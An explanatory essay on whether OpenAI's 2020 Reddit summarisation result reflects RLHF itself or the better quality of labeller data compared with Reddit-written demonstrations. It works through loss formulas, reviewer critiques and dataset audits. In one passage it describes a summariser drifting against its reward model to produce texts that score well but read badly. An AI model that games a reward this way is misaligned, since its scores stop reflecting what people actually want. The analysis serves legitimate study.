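# Demonstration quality as a confound when reinforcement learning from feedback is compared with supervised training

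## Background: learning to summarise from examples and from judgments

A language model can learn to summarise from summaries that people write for it to imitate, or from people's judgments about which of two existing summaries is better. Training on the written summaries is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and training on the judgments usually uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A comparison of the two methods is hard to interpret when the data differ in quality, for instance when the writers were in a hurry and the judges were paid, trained and checked. The quality of the written summaries is then a confound, a second difference in how the models were trained that could explain the result by itself.

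In the best-known case, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reported that, on posts from the discussion site Reddit, OpenAI's feedback-trained summarisers beat much larger imitation-trained ones. One post in the paper is short enough to follow through the whole procedure. A twenty-year-old man is going on his first ever date the next day, with a girl he met at a festival. They will cycle for half an hour to the beach, it is not warm enough to swim, and he is nervous and wants tips. Under the label TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), he added his own summary: first date after three years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified, what to bring and what to do.

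### Imitating a written summary

Training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Such a model continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. For example, it may follow a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

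SFT keeps the next-token training and changes the text. The model now sees pairs of a post and a summary, and the summary in each pair is a demonstration, an output for the model to imitate. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the post and $y$ is the demonstration, which has $T$ tokens. Its $t$-th token is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before that one. The model is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability it gives to the correct next token after the post and the summary so far. All logarithms are natural. The sum covers only the tokens of the summary. Lambert explains that the input tokens are usually left out so that the model learns to write answers and not questions.

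If the word "terrified" in the beach summary is treated as one token, it adds 4.6 to the loss when the model gives it a probability of 0.01, and 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. Training therefore pushes the probability up. The post describes only being "a bit scared", and a careful summariser might have chosen a milder word, but the formula has no term for that. It weights every token of every demonstration equally, whoever wrote it. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, describe SFT as training a model to imitate examples of good summaries without defining what makes a summary good. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identifies SFT with behavioural cloning, the simplest imitation learning method, in which a system copies an expert's actions one at a time.

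### Turning choices into a score

The other kind of data is the comparison, which consists of a post, two candidate summaries, and a person's judgment of which summary is better. Stiennon and colleagues hired labellers to make these judgments and told them to consider first whether a summary captures the essence of the post, then whether it is clear and accurate, and to give less weight to purpose, brevity and style.

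Summary A of the beach post, which their supervised model produced, mentions a date at the beach with a girl met a few days ago and includes a question about what to bring and do. Summary B describes a first ever date, mentions that the couple will cycle there and that the writer is a bit nervous, and includes a request for tips. If a labeller picks B, she has written nothing for the model to copy, and she has judged only that B is better than A, not that it is good.

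A verdict of this kind cannot go into the SFT loss, so researchers first train a reward model on the comparisons. It takes a post and a summary and returns one number, the score. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from the supervised summariser by adding a final layer with a single output. What connects scores to verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

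$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \sigma(r_B - r_A), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The scores of the two summaries are $r_A$ and $r_B$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If B scores 0.5 more than A, then $e^{-0.5}$ is about 0.61 and the probability is 1/1.61, or about 62%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both would not change the probability. This let Stiennon and colleagues shift their scale so that the reference summaries, which Reddit users had written under their own posts, scored zero on average.

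The reward model's loss follows directly:

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\psi(x, y_w) - r_\psi(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

$D$ is the set of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, $y_w$ is the summary that won and $y_l$ is the one that lost. $r_\psi(x, y)$ is the score of summary $y$ for post $x$, and $\psi$ represents the reward model's adjustable numbers. When B scores 0.5 higher than A and the labeller chooses B, the loss is 0.47. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 0.97. Training adjusts $\psi$ so that the scores predict as many of the labellers' choices as possible.

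Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small improvements to existing summaries and recorded how the reward model's score changed. In a summary about pining for somebody, replacing "a guy" with "my ex" raised the score by 0.69, which corresponds to odds of two to one in favour of the edited version. The reward model also made mistakes, such as lowering the score of a summary about a smashed phone by 0.64 after an edit that the labeller had meant as an improvement.

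The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single score for each summary can explain people's choices. This is doubtful when some judges care about coverage and others about brevity, because no single scale can match everyone's choices. Sun thinks that real preference data may rarely satisfy the assumption, while Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well. Their disagreement matters more when someone uses the model to infer the result of a comparison nobody made than when labellers compare two systems directly.

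### Training the summariser against the score

In the third step the summariser practises on its own output. It begins as a copy of the supervised model, reads a post, produces a summary and receives a score for the whole text. A reinforcement learning algorithm, in the 2020 work one called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the model so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. This step needs posts but no written summaries. The objective is

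$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r_\psi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The model in training is $\pi_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and $y \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x)$ means that this model wrote the summary itself. The fixed supervised model is $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. The fraction is how many times more probable the summary has become since training began, and $\beta$ sets how heavily such a change is penalised. The logarithm of the fraction, averaged over the model's own summaries, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

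Suppose the model samples summary B for the beach post, the reward model scores it 1.2, and B is now about 55 times as probable as under the supervised model. The natural logarithm of 55 is about 4. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used for their main models, the penalty is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, and B's net reward is 1.0. Their larger feedback model, with 6.7 billion parameters, ended 14 nats away from its starting point, so its penalty averaged about 0.7. After training, that model did write summary B for the post.

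The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, fitted to a limited range of summaries. A summariser that drifts far enough will produce texts that score well but read badly. As Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty, labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the predicted preference stayed high. The penalty also discourages the model from giving nearly the same output every time. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had already combined a reward model with a penalty of this form in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that it remains prevalent in PPO training. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert places it between SFT and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems.

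### Choosing the best of several summaries

A reward model is useful even if the summariser never trains against it. In best-of-N, the supervised model writes N different summaries of the same post, such as four for the beach post, and the user keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

How much this gains, measured by the score itself, follows from a counting argument. Add one fresh summary from the same model to the N already drawn. Each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one comes out on top once in N + 1 times, and the selected summary beats it the rest of the time. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves this result, a win rate of N/(N + 1), together with a ceiling on the drift from the original model:

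$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With N = 4, the selected summary wins 80% of the time, with a KL divergence of at most 0.64 nats. With N = 64, it wins 98% of the time, with a divergence of at most 3.2 nats. These win rates are based on the reward model's scores, and people will agree with them only as far as those scores predict human judgments. The method also takes more computation, because it has to generate and score N summaries for each one a reader sees.

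### Win rates and log-odds

Researchers also use human comparisons to evaluate the trained models. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer its output to a fixed alternative. For the Reddit models, that alternative is the reference summary, so the same texts serve as demonstrations in training and as the baseline in evaluation.

Changes in win rate are hard to compare, because a rise from 50% to 62% and one from 88% to 92% can reflect about the same improvement in quality. The Bradley-Terry model provides a scale on which the two rises are about equal. If $p$ is the win rate, the log-odds $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$ are the difference in scores that would produce $p$ under the model.

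| Score difference (log-odds) | Odds of winning | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 1.0 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 2.5 | 12.2 to 1 | 92% |

Stiennon and colleagues interpret their scores this way, saying that a summary scoring 0.5 nats lower is about 1.6 times less likely to be preferred. The scale also allows indirect comparisons. If one model beats the references 62% of the time and another 38%, their log-odds are 0.5 and −0.5. The gap is 1.0, so the first should beat the second in about 73% of direct contests. This prediction assumes a single scale. It is also approximate, because a win rate pools easy and hard posts and the conversion from win rate to log-odds is not linear.

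### What a confound is

A baker buys a new oven and switches to better flour for its first loaf. Her customers prefer this loaf to her old bread, but that does not show that the oven was worth the money. The flour is a confound because it changed at the same time as the oven and itself affects the taste. If she used the same flour in both ovens, the new one's advantage might shrink or vanish. It might also grow, if the old oven makes worse bread from the better flour than from the ordinary flour.

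In the summarisation experiment, SFT trains on summaries that people have written, while the reward model trains on people's choices between summaries. An experimenter therefore cannot compare the two training methods by giving them the same data, and has to decide what would count as data of equal quality.

One summariser learned only from the casual writing of Reddit users. The other learned from that writing too, and then from the careful judgments of trained labellers. Its better summaries could have come from the quality of the human data or from the method of training.

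## The 2020 Reddit experiment and the baseline it lacked

Stiennon and colleagues started from pretrained models built like GPT-3. They trained supervised baselines with 1.3, 3, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, then trained feedback models starting from the 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameter baselines.

### The Reddit summaries

The summaries came from an existing collection of about three million Reddit posts, known as the TL;DR dataset. The researchers filtered it automatically, removing nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, posts from forums that a general reader could not follow, posts longer than 512 tokens, and posts whose titles marked them as updates to an earlier story. That left 287,790 posts.

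For the supervised baselines, they also filtered the summaries, removing those with too much profanity and those shorter than 24 or longer than 48 tokens. This left 123,169 post-summary pairs, of which they held back about 5% for validation. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships.

The length rule also acted as a crude quality filter. Stiennon and colleagues had noticed that summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor, and their reward model later scored the discarded summaries more than 0.5 nats lower on average. The supervised models therefore learned from filtered Reddit text. But none of the rules checked whether a summary was faithful to its post, and the beach summary passed all of them despite its overstated "terrified".

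### The labellers

About 80 contractors provided the human judgments. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, the company hired them through outside vendors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary. OpenAI took care with these contractors because labellers in its previous project on human preferences had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, and the quality of the trained models had reflected those ratings.

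Stiennon and colleagues first did many comparisons themselves and wrote instructions based on what they learned. New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. Before each comparison, a labeller read the summaries without the post and wrote down what she took them to mean, which brought out ambiguities she might have missed after reading the post. She then marked on a nine-point scale how confident she was that one summary was better. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a common pool so that the researchers could check labellers against one another. The researchers also ran a chat room, held office hours and occasional video calls, and dismissed the weakest labellers.

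On summaries from the 1.3 billion parameter supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers reported labeller-researcher agreement of about 73% over the whole training set, so single judgments were noisy. Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually collected one judgment per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Discarding less confident judgments, or those from labellers with lower agreement rates, did not improve the reward model.

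The final set had 64,832 comparisons. In about 28,000 of them, or more than 40%, one of the two summaries was a Reddit reference. The reward model could therefore learn directly from trained readers' judgments of where the references fell short. The supervised models were trained on the references themselves, without any of these judgments.

### What the labellers preferred

In the main evaluation, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. In log-odds, these win rates are 0.45 and −0.28, a gap of 0.73. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the small feedback model would beat the large supervised one in about 67% of direct comparisons. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model beat the reference summaries about 70% of the time.

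Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage of the post's important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. They gave an overall 7 to 45% of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, compared with 20% from the supervised model of the same size and 23% of the reference summaries. Feedback models scored higher on all four ratings, with the largest difference in coverage.

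The tenfold difference in size makes the result impressive and rules out the explanation that the supervised models were too small for the task. It does not show whether the training data or the training method made the difference, because the 13-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the same casual Reddit summaries as the smaller ones. The ratings are consistent with the data being the limit, since the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model earned top marks nearly as often as the summaries it had learned from.

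The researchers also tested the Reddit-trained models on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, without further training. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model averaged 5.25 out of 7 for overall quality, and the supervised model of the same size averaged 4.41. A third model, fine-tuned on the news dataset's own summaries, averaged 5.4 but wrote much longer summaries. The first two models differ in the same ways here as they do on Reddit posts, so testing them on news does not remove the confound.

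### The control for length

One difference between the models was visible in the summaries themselves. The feedback models wrote longer ones, close to the limit of 48 tokens, because labellers tended to prefer them. To estimate how much this mattered, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons, which amounts to a Bradley-Terry model with one extra term:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(q_A - q_B + c \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

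Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are fitted scores for the two systems that produced the summaries, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the summaries, and $c$ is the fitted weight on length. When the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, and the rest of the formula gives the predicted preference between summaries of the same length.

Adjusting for length lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's win rate against the references from 70% to about 65%. In log-odds, the drop is from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounts for roughly a quarter of the model's lead over the references. The researchers estimated that length accounts for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. The two shares can differ because the adjustment also changes the supervised model's win rate.

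The regression simplifies by giving length the same weight for every system. Longer summaries can also cover more of the post, which labellers were instructed to reward, so the adjustment may remove some real quality as well as padding. The feedback model learned its preference for length from its data. A supervised model trained only on the longer references might have learned some of the same preference without any reinforcement learning.

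### What else differed

The researchers directly estimated the effect of length on the results, but not the effects of the other differences. The table lists those differences and what the researchers measured about each.

| Difference | Supervised models | Feedback models | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of human data | Reddit users | Reddit users, then about 80 contractors | Nothing that separates the two |
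| Paid labour | None for the summaries | Thousands of labeller hours | Nothing |
| Quality control | Automatic filters | The same filters, then training and monitoring of labellers | Agreement rates, without their effect on the summaries |
| Posts used in training | About 117,000 | The same, then about 273,000 for reinforcement learning | Nothing |
| Precision of the weights | 16-bit | 32-bit | Effect on the supervised loss |
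| Length of summaries | Closer to the references | Near the 48-token limit | About a third of the gap at 6.7 billion parameters |
| Judges of the results | Had given these models no training data | Had also supplied the comparisons | Agreement between judges and researchers |

The precision of the weights is the number of bits used to store each of a model's parameters. The researchers had found that 32 bits helped reinforcement learning, so they used 32 for those runs but kept 16 for the supervised Reddit models. They write that they forgot to correct for this in the human evaluations. They estimate that the effect on the supervised loss was equivalent to making the model less than 20% larger. This is too small to matter, because the result held despite a tenfold difference in model size.

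The additional posts are harder to attribute to either the method or the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning needs only the post, so the researchers could use all 287,790 apart from the held-out 5%, including those whose summaries they had rejected. Learning from a post without a good summary is a real advantage of the method, but it exists here because so many of the Reddit summaries were unsuitable. If labellers had written the summaries, the supervised models could have used those posts as well.

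The last row of the table matters most for interpreting the win rates. OpenAI's labellers supplied the comparisons and also judged the finished models, so the feedback models were trained towards the preferences of the people who would evaluate them. The models are unlikely to have merely learned some quirk of the labellers, because on the main evaluation labellers agreed with the researchers 73% of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with each other. But the researchers had taught the labellers that a good summary conveys the post to somebody who cannot read it. The Reddit users did not know this standard and wrote their summaries to go with the post.

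### The comparison that was too expensive

In an appendix on their choice of baselines, Stiennon and colleagues write that a fair comparison with supervised methods would have meant having labellers spend a similar amount of time writing high-quality demonstrations, and then fine-tuning a model on them in the ordinary way. They call this "prohibitively expensive". They repeat the point in the limitations section and leave the experiment to future work. OpenAI also acknowledged the missing comparison in its announcement, and cautioned that beating the references probably did not amount to human-level performance, since the references were not of the highest possible quality.

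The three passages describe the missing baseline as one with similar labeller time, an equivalent amount of demonstrations, or a similar budget, and these would produce different datasets. Suppose, as an invented example, that a comparison takes three minutes and a careful summary takes ten. The 64,832 comparisons would then take about 3,200 hours, enough time to write about 19,000 summaries, a sixth of the number the supervised models trained on. Writing 64,832 summaries would take about 10,800 hours. A supervised model on an equal budget would therefore probably have had far fewer examples than the Reddit model, and its success would have depended on whether better examples made up for having fewer of them.

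Cost was a constraint, because Stiennon and colleagues had already paid for thousands of labeller hours and an equal-labour baseline would have roughly doubled that cost. A smaller trial, with a few thousand written summaries, would have cost less and indicated roughly how large the data effect was, but they do not discuss one.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives reasons for regarding its supervised baselines as strong. A 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a news dataset by the same supervised procedure scored 42.49 on ROUGE-1, a standard measure of how many single words a summary shares with the reference. That was slightly above the 42.04 of the best system from mid-2019, but below two newer systems at 43.52 and 44.20. The paper also cites PEGASUS, an earlier supervised summariser with about 500 million parameters. Its developers had tested it on a similar set of Reddit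 posts, and human judges had found its summaries worse than the references.

This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the word "strong" suggests. A good ROUGE score shows that the model learned to produce text resembling its demonstrations, but not that the demonstrations were good. The same paper reports that ROUGE agreed with labellers only about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models, and about 50%, no better than chance, on those from the feedback model. PEGASUS was also trained to imitate existing summaries, so its weakness has the same two possible explanations.

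The researchers also expected reward modelling to be more likely to scale to tasks where good demonstrations take great skill or a lot of time to produce. This is plausible, because people can often recognise good work that they could not do themselves. But writing a summary of at most 48 tokens is not such a task, since any of the 80 contractors could have done it. The Reddit experiment therefore provides little evidence for the expectation, and well-written demonstrations might compete with reward modelling on summaries this short.

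### The reviewers and a forum post

NeurIPS accepted *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) and published the four reviewers' reports. None of the reviewers asked for demonstrations written by labellers. The first came closest, remarking in passing that reference summaries of this sort are "usually noisy", but drew no conclusion about the supervised baseline. That reviewer's main requests concerned the paper's novelty and a test of training directly on ROUGE. The second called the baselines worthy, found the claims convincing, and wanted a comparison with PEGASUS. The third asked how the quality and diversity of the training comparisons affected the reward model, a question about the feedback data and not the demonstrations. The fourth wanted the 2019 preference-trained system as a baseline and did not accept that a close relationship with labellers counted as a contribution.

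In their reply, the team disagreed on that last point. They believed that onboarding labellers, monitoring agreement and giving feedback had been important for the strong results, and they saw the usual practice of crowdsourcing with little supervision as a serious obstacle. Their argument also strengthens the case for the missing baseline, because if careful human work made that much difference to the comparisons, it could well have mattered for the demonstrations too. Two reviewers raised their scores after reading the reply, one from 2 to 6.

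Soon after the paper appeared, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published a LessWrong post, *on learning to summarize*, objecting that the paper had combined two separate ideas. The first is to collect people's preferences between a model's outputs and use them somehow to improve the model. The second is to use reinforcement learning to raise a score given to a whole text. The blogger found it hard to tell how much of the success came from a good reward model and how much from reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computation and is often unstable. The paper's best-of-N results are relevant here because they come from using the reward model without reinforcement learning.

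nostalgebraist also noticed that the final judges appeared to be the same people who had supplied the training comparisons, and worried that this came close to evaluating a model on its training data. A model trained on Reddit summaries had produced summaries that people liked about as much as Reddit summaries, and a model trained on what the labellers liked had produced summaries that they liked more. In the blogger's view, any other outcome would have meant that something had gone badly wrong.

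The criticism is right that a win over a model with no access to the labellers' standard cannot show which way of supplying that standard works best. But it is a little too dismissive of the result. Training on preferences can fail, as the 2019 project had shown. Its summariser mostly copied sentences from the source, and the labellers approved of this while the researchers did not. It was also not obvious in advance that a model of 1.3 billion parameters would beat one of 13 billion.

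The post then proposes adding annotations to the Reddit data "in some way", training by ordinary supervised learning, and seeing how much of the difference disappears. This is close to the baseline that the researchers had called too expensive, but broader, because an annotation need not be a newly written summary. For example, the blogger suggested that annotators could mark the specific words that make a text wrong, such as a false capital city, and that training could then lower the probability of those words directly. A commenter under the post guessed that the improvement over the 2019 system came mainly from better labels and a larger model. Nobody in the discussion had data to test either idea.

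Later researchers have repeated the 2020 comparison with other models. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) rebuilt the whole procedure with the openly available Pythia models, starting from the same Reddit summaries. Its feedback models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed the 1.3 billion model that OpenAI had released. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) also fine-tunes on about 117,000 of the Reddit summaries before any training on preferences, and describes this as standard practice. In *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), summarisers trained with PPO beat a supervised model in 63.6% to 70.4% of comparisons, depending on the model and on whether a reward model or GPT-4 was the judge. These repetitions make it unlikely that the gain was peculiar to one laboratory. But repeating the experiment cannot show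 how much of the gain comes from the data and how much from the method as long as the supervised model learns from whatever summaries Reddit users happened to write.

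## What demonstration quality means and how it limits imitation

Demonstration quality means how good the demonstrations are by the standard of the final evaluation. In the 2020 experiment, OpenAI's standard was that a good summary conveys the post to somebody who cannot read it. The Reddit summaries could fall short of this in several ways, some of which would limit an imitating model more than others.

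### Faults in a summary and in a collection

Some invented summaries of the beach post show different ways a demonstration can be poor. "Going swimming with my girlfriend tomorrow, any tips?" contains factual errors, because the post rules out swimming and the two have only just met. "Got a date tomorrow, any tips?" is accurate but omits that this is his first date and that they are going to the beach. "Boy meets girl, boy googles beach" might amuse someone who has just read the post but would baffle anyone else. Its author succeeded at what he intended, and the summary is poor only because the evaluator wanted something else. Uneven quality is a property of a whole collection rather than of a single summary. If a third of the writers take care and the rest rush, the average can be mediocre even though many of the demonstrations are excellent.

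The quality of demonstrations is separate from their quantity, length and variety. A dataset of a hundred thousand summaries can still be careless work. The guidelines of DUC2004, an older news collection that *References Matter* (2025) describes, limit each summary to 75 characters. A summary that short may be excellent for its purpose, though a labeller who wants coverage will mark it down. Another collection, GUMSum, has five human summaries for each of 48 documents. These summaries vary because even careful writers choose different words and details, so the variety is not a flaw. GUMSum's guidelines also call for a summary that can stand in for its source. OpenAI's labellers had the same purpose in mind, but Reddit users did not.

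These properties are hard to separate in practice. Longer summaries usually omit less, and keeping only the best demonstrations leaves fewer of them.

### What audits of reference summaries found

Stiennon and colleagues tested a news baseline that involved no learning and copied the first three sentences of the article. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, labellers rated the copied sentences 6.23 out of 7 on average for overall quality and the dataset's reference summaries 5.54. Most of the difference came from length, because the copied sentences averaged 475 characters and the references 314. A regression predicts that the copied sentences would have scored 5.68 at the references' length, which reduces the gap from 0.69 points to 0.14. Even then, the references scored lower than the copied sentences, although summaries written by people should score higher.

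The researchers suspected a labelling error and checked. In 20 of 143 comparisons, the labeller had preferred the copied sentences by three points or more, and had preferred the reference by as much in only 7. Of the 20 references in the first group, 13 omitted a key point and 10 added information that was not in the article, so at least three did both. Leaving out those 20 cases, about one in seven, would have raised the references' relative score by about half a point, so they accounted for much of the references' poor result.

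The likely cause was the purpose of the texts. They were "highlights" from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset does not include. An evaluator who reads a highlight without its headline may therefore think it omits or invents information.

The evidence on the Reddit summaries is weaker. It comes mainly from the reward model's low scores for the summaries that the filters discarded, and that model was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Since the filters removed many summaries for being short, this bias may explain part of their low scores.

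Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, audited XSum, a dataset of BBC articles in which each reference summary is the single sentence a journalist wrote to introduce the article. Three trained annotators checked each of 500 articles and marked any words in the summary that the article did not support. Of the references, 76.9% contained words that all three annotators marked. The journalist had added outside information in 73.1% of the references and misrepresented something in the article in 7.4%.

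Much of the added information was probably true. One reference gives the year of a London mayoral election as 2016, although the article does not mention the year. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were factual and checked only those made by the models. BERTS2S, the best of the systems they tested, was fine-tuned on these references and added unsupported content in 73.1% of its summaries, nearly as often as the journalists. Yet the annotators unanimously judged only about one in nine of those summaries to be true. Another model fine-tuned on XSum correctly supplied the year 2016 but also invented a Conservative politician, "Zac Goldwin", and described him as trying to become Labour's candidate.

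A sentence can thus be a good summary for BBC readers but a harmful demonstration. The journalist knew the election year, but a model that imitates her learns that introductions often contain details from outside the article, whether or not it knows those details. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) raises the same concern about XL-Sum, a collection of summaries scraped from the web, whose references may be "impossible examples" that encourage invention. The XL-Sum references scored lowest on every consistency measure in that evaluation, well below a set of human summaries written to a higher standard.

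The type of error in the references also seems to carry over to the models. *FEQA* (2020) reports that models trained on XSum made up information more often, while those trained on the CNN and *Daily Mail* references contradicted the source more often. Two of the XSum models made faithfulness errors in more than half of their sentences. The datasets differ in their articles and in how freely the references rephrase them, so the comparison is suggestive but not controlled.

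Recent audits disagree about how good human references are. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites studies in which even openly available language models beat the references of well-established datasets. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), human summaries of meetings scored 80.8 for faithfulness but only 15.1 for completeness, and the human references did worse overall than the weakest small model. Their main fault was omission, although writers who aim to be brief also lose points for completeness.

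Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, found the opposite on five other datasets, including science news, European legislation and very long documents. Crowd annotators ranked the human references above summaries by five recent models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 66% to 90% of pairings. The references were more informative and faithful, but annotators found the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent.

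Liu and colleagues also found that scores depended heavily on how they defined an error. When they checked claims only against the source text, the human summaries of science news scored below the average of the five models. When they also checked against outside knowledge, the human summaries recovered, because much of what the writers had added was correct explanation. These audits show that particular collections of human summaries, especially those scraped from text written for another purpose, make poor references for the way researchers use them. They do not show that people write poor summaries in general.

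### What a perfect imitator learns

These faults suggest an explanation of the 2020 result that does not involve reinforcement learning. If SFT reproduces the distribution of its demonstrations, and the supervised models were already nearly as good as the demonstrations they were trained on, better demonstrations would have produced better models.

The claim about SFT follows from its loss. Let $d(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a demonstrator writes summary $y$ for post $x$. The average loss for that post splits into two parts:

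$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim d}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(d) + \mathrm{KL}\big(d \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

$H(d)$ is the entropy of the demonstrators, which measures how unpredictable their writing is and does not depend on the model. The second part, the KL divergence from the demonstrators to the model, is zero only when the model gives every summary the same probability as the demonstrators do. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes SFT as minimising this divergence.

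Under the formula, a model that improves on the demonstrators has a higher loss than one that matches them. Suppose a third of the demonstrations are poor, and a model writes poor summaries only 1% of the time while matching the demonstrators in every other respect. Its loss is about 0.9 nats higher than that of a model that writes poor summaries a third of the time. Training would therefore push the better model to write more poor summaries.

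An invented example shows the effect of changing the data. A collection contains equal numbers of good, fair and poor summaries, with Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 0 and −1. One model imitates the full collection and another imitates only the good third. Two more start from the model of the full collection and train against a reward model that scores each grade correctly. The exact solution to their training objective multiplies each summary's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. With $\beta = 1$, the multipliers for good, fair and poor summaries are 2.72, 1 and 0.37.

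| | Imitates all | Imitates the best third | Judgments, β = 1 | Judgments, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good summaries | 33% | 100% | 67% | 87% |
| Fair summaries | 33% | 0% | 24% | 12% |
| Poor summaries | 33% | 0% | 9% | 2% |
| Win rate against a random demonstration | 50% | 70% | 62% | 67% |

The model that imitates every demonstration necessarily ties with its references. Training on judgments shifts weight from the poor summaries to the good ones, and as the penalty for drifting shrinks, the result approaches what imitating only the best third would achieve. An experimenter who compared only the first and last columns would find a large advantage for feedback and miss that imitating only the best demonstrations does at least as well.

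Training on judgments and selecting demonstrations differ when the model can write something that none of the demonstrators wrote. Suppose the model that imitates all the demonstrations can combine what it has learned to produce an excellent summary, with a score of 2, and does so about 1% of the time, with the rest of its summaries divided equally among the other grades. Training on judgments with $\beta = 0.5$ would raise that share to about 16%. Selecting demonstrations cannot reward such summaries directly, because the collection contains none.

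### How a model can beat its own references

In practice, supervised models can also produce better output than their demonstrations, because users seldom sample from the full distribution. For the final evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues had every model take the most probable token at each step, since this produced better summaries than more random sampling. Doing so can remove faults that vary between summaries. If writers of good summaries all settle on nearly the same sentence, while poor summaries go wrong in twenty different ways, each poor version is improbable and the model will avoid them all. Faults that the writers share will remain. For example, if most highlights leave out information already in the headline, the most probable summary will leave it out too.

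In the news results, T5, a supervised summariser with 11 billion parameters, outscored the CNN and *Daily Mail* references it was trained on, 5.92 to 5.54. Its summaries were almost identical in length to the references. T5 copied much more from the articles, with a word-pair overlap of 69% compared with 37% for the references, which may have kept it from adding unsupported information. OpenAI's own model, fine-tuned on the same dataset, scored slightly below the references.

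Scientific abstracts show a similar split. *Less is More* (Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas, 2026) audited 10,000 abstracts that researchers wrote for their own biomedical papers. On AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well a source supports a summary, the abstracts averaged 0.62, while summaries by a model fine-tuned on 1,000 random abstracts averaged 0.81. On G-Eval, in which a language model grades consistency, coherence and relevance, the abstracts scored higher than the model, 0.90 to 0.83. Imitation therefore does not strictly limit every kind of quality, and the claim that SFT reproduces its demonstrations is better understood as a tendency.

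### How close the 2020 models were to their references

The supervised Reddit models came close to their references in both win rate and top marks. Measured by win rate, the small feedback model led the large supervised model by 0.73 log-odds. A perfect imitator, which would tie with the references, would have closed 0.28 of that gap. Closing the remaining 0.45 required summaries better than the Reddit users', which the supervised loss did not reward. By this rough estimate, more than half of the lead was out of reach for a model imitating that dataset, except through the kind of sampling luck that helped T5.

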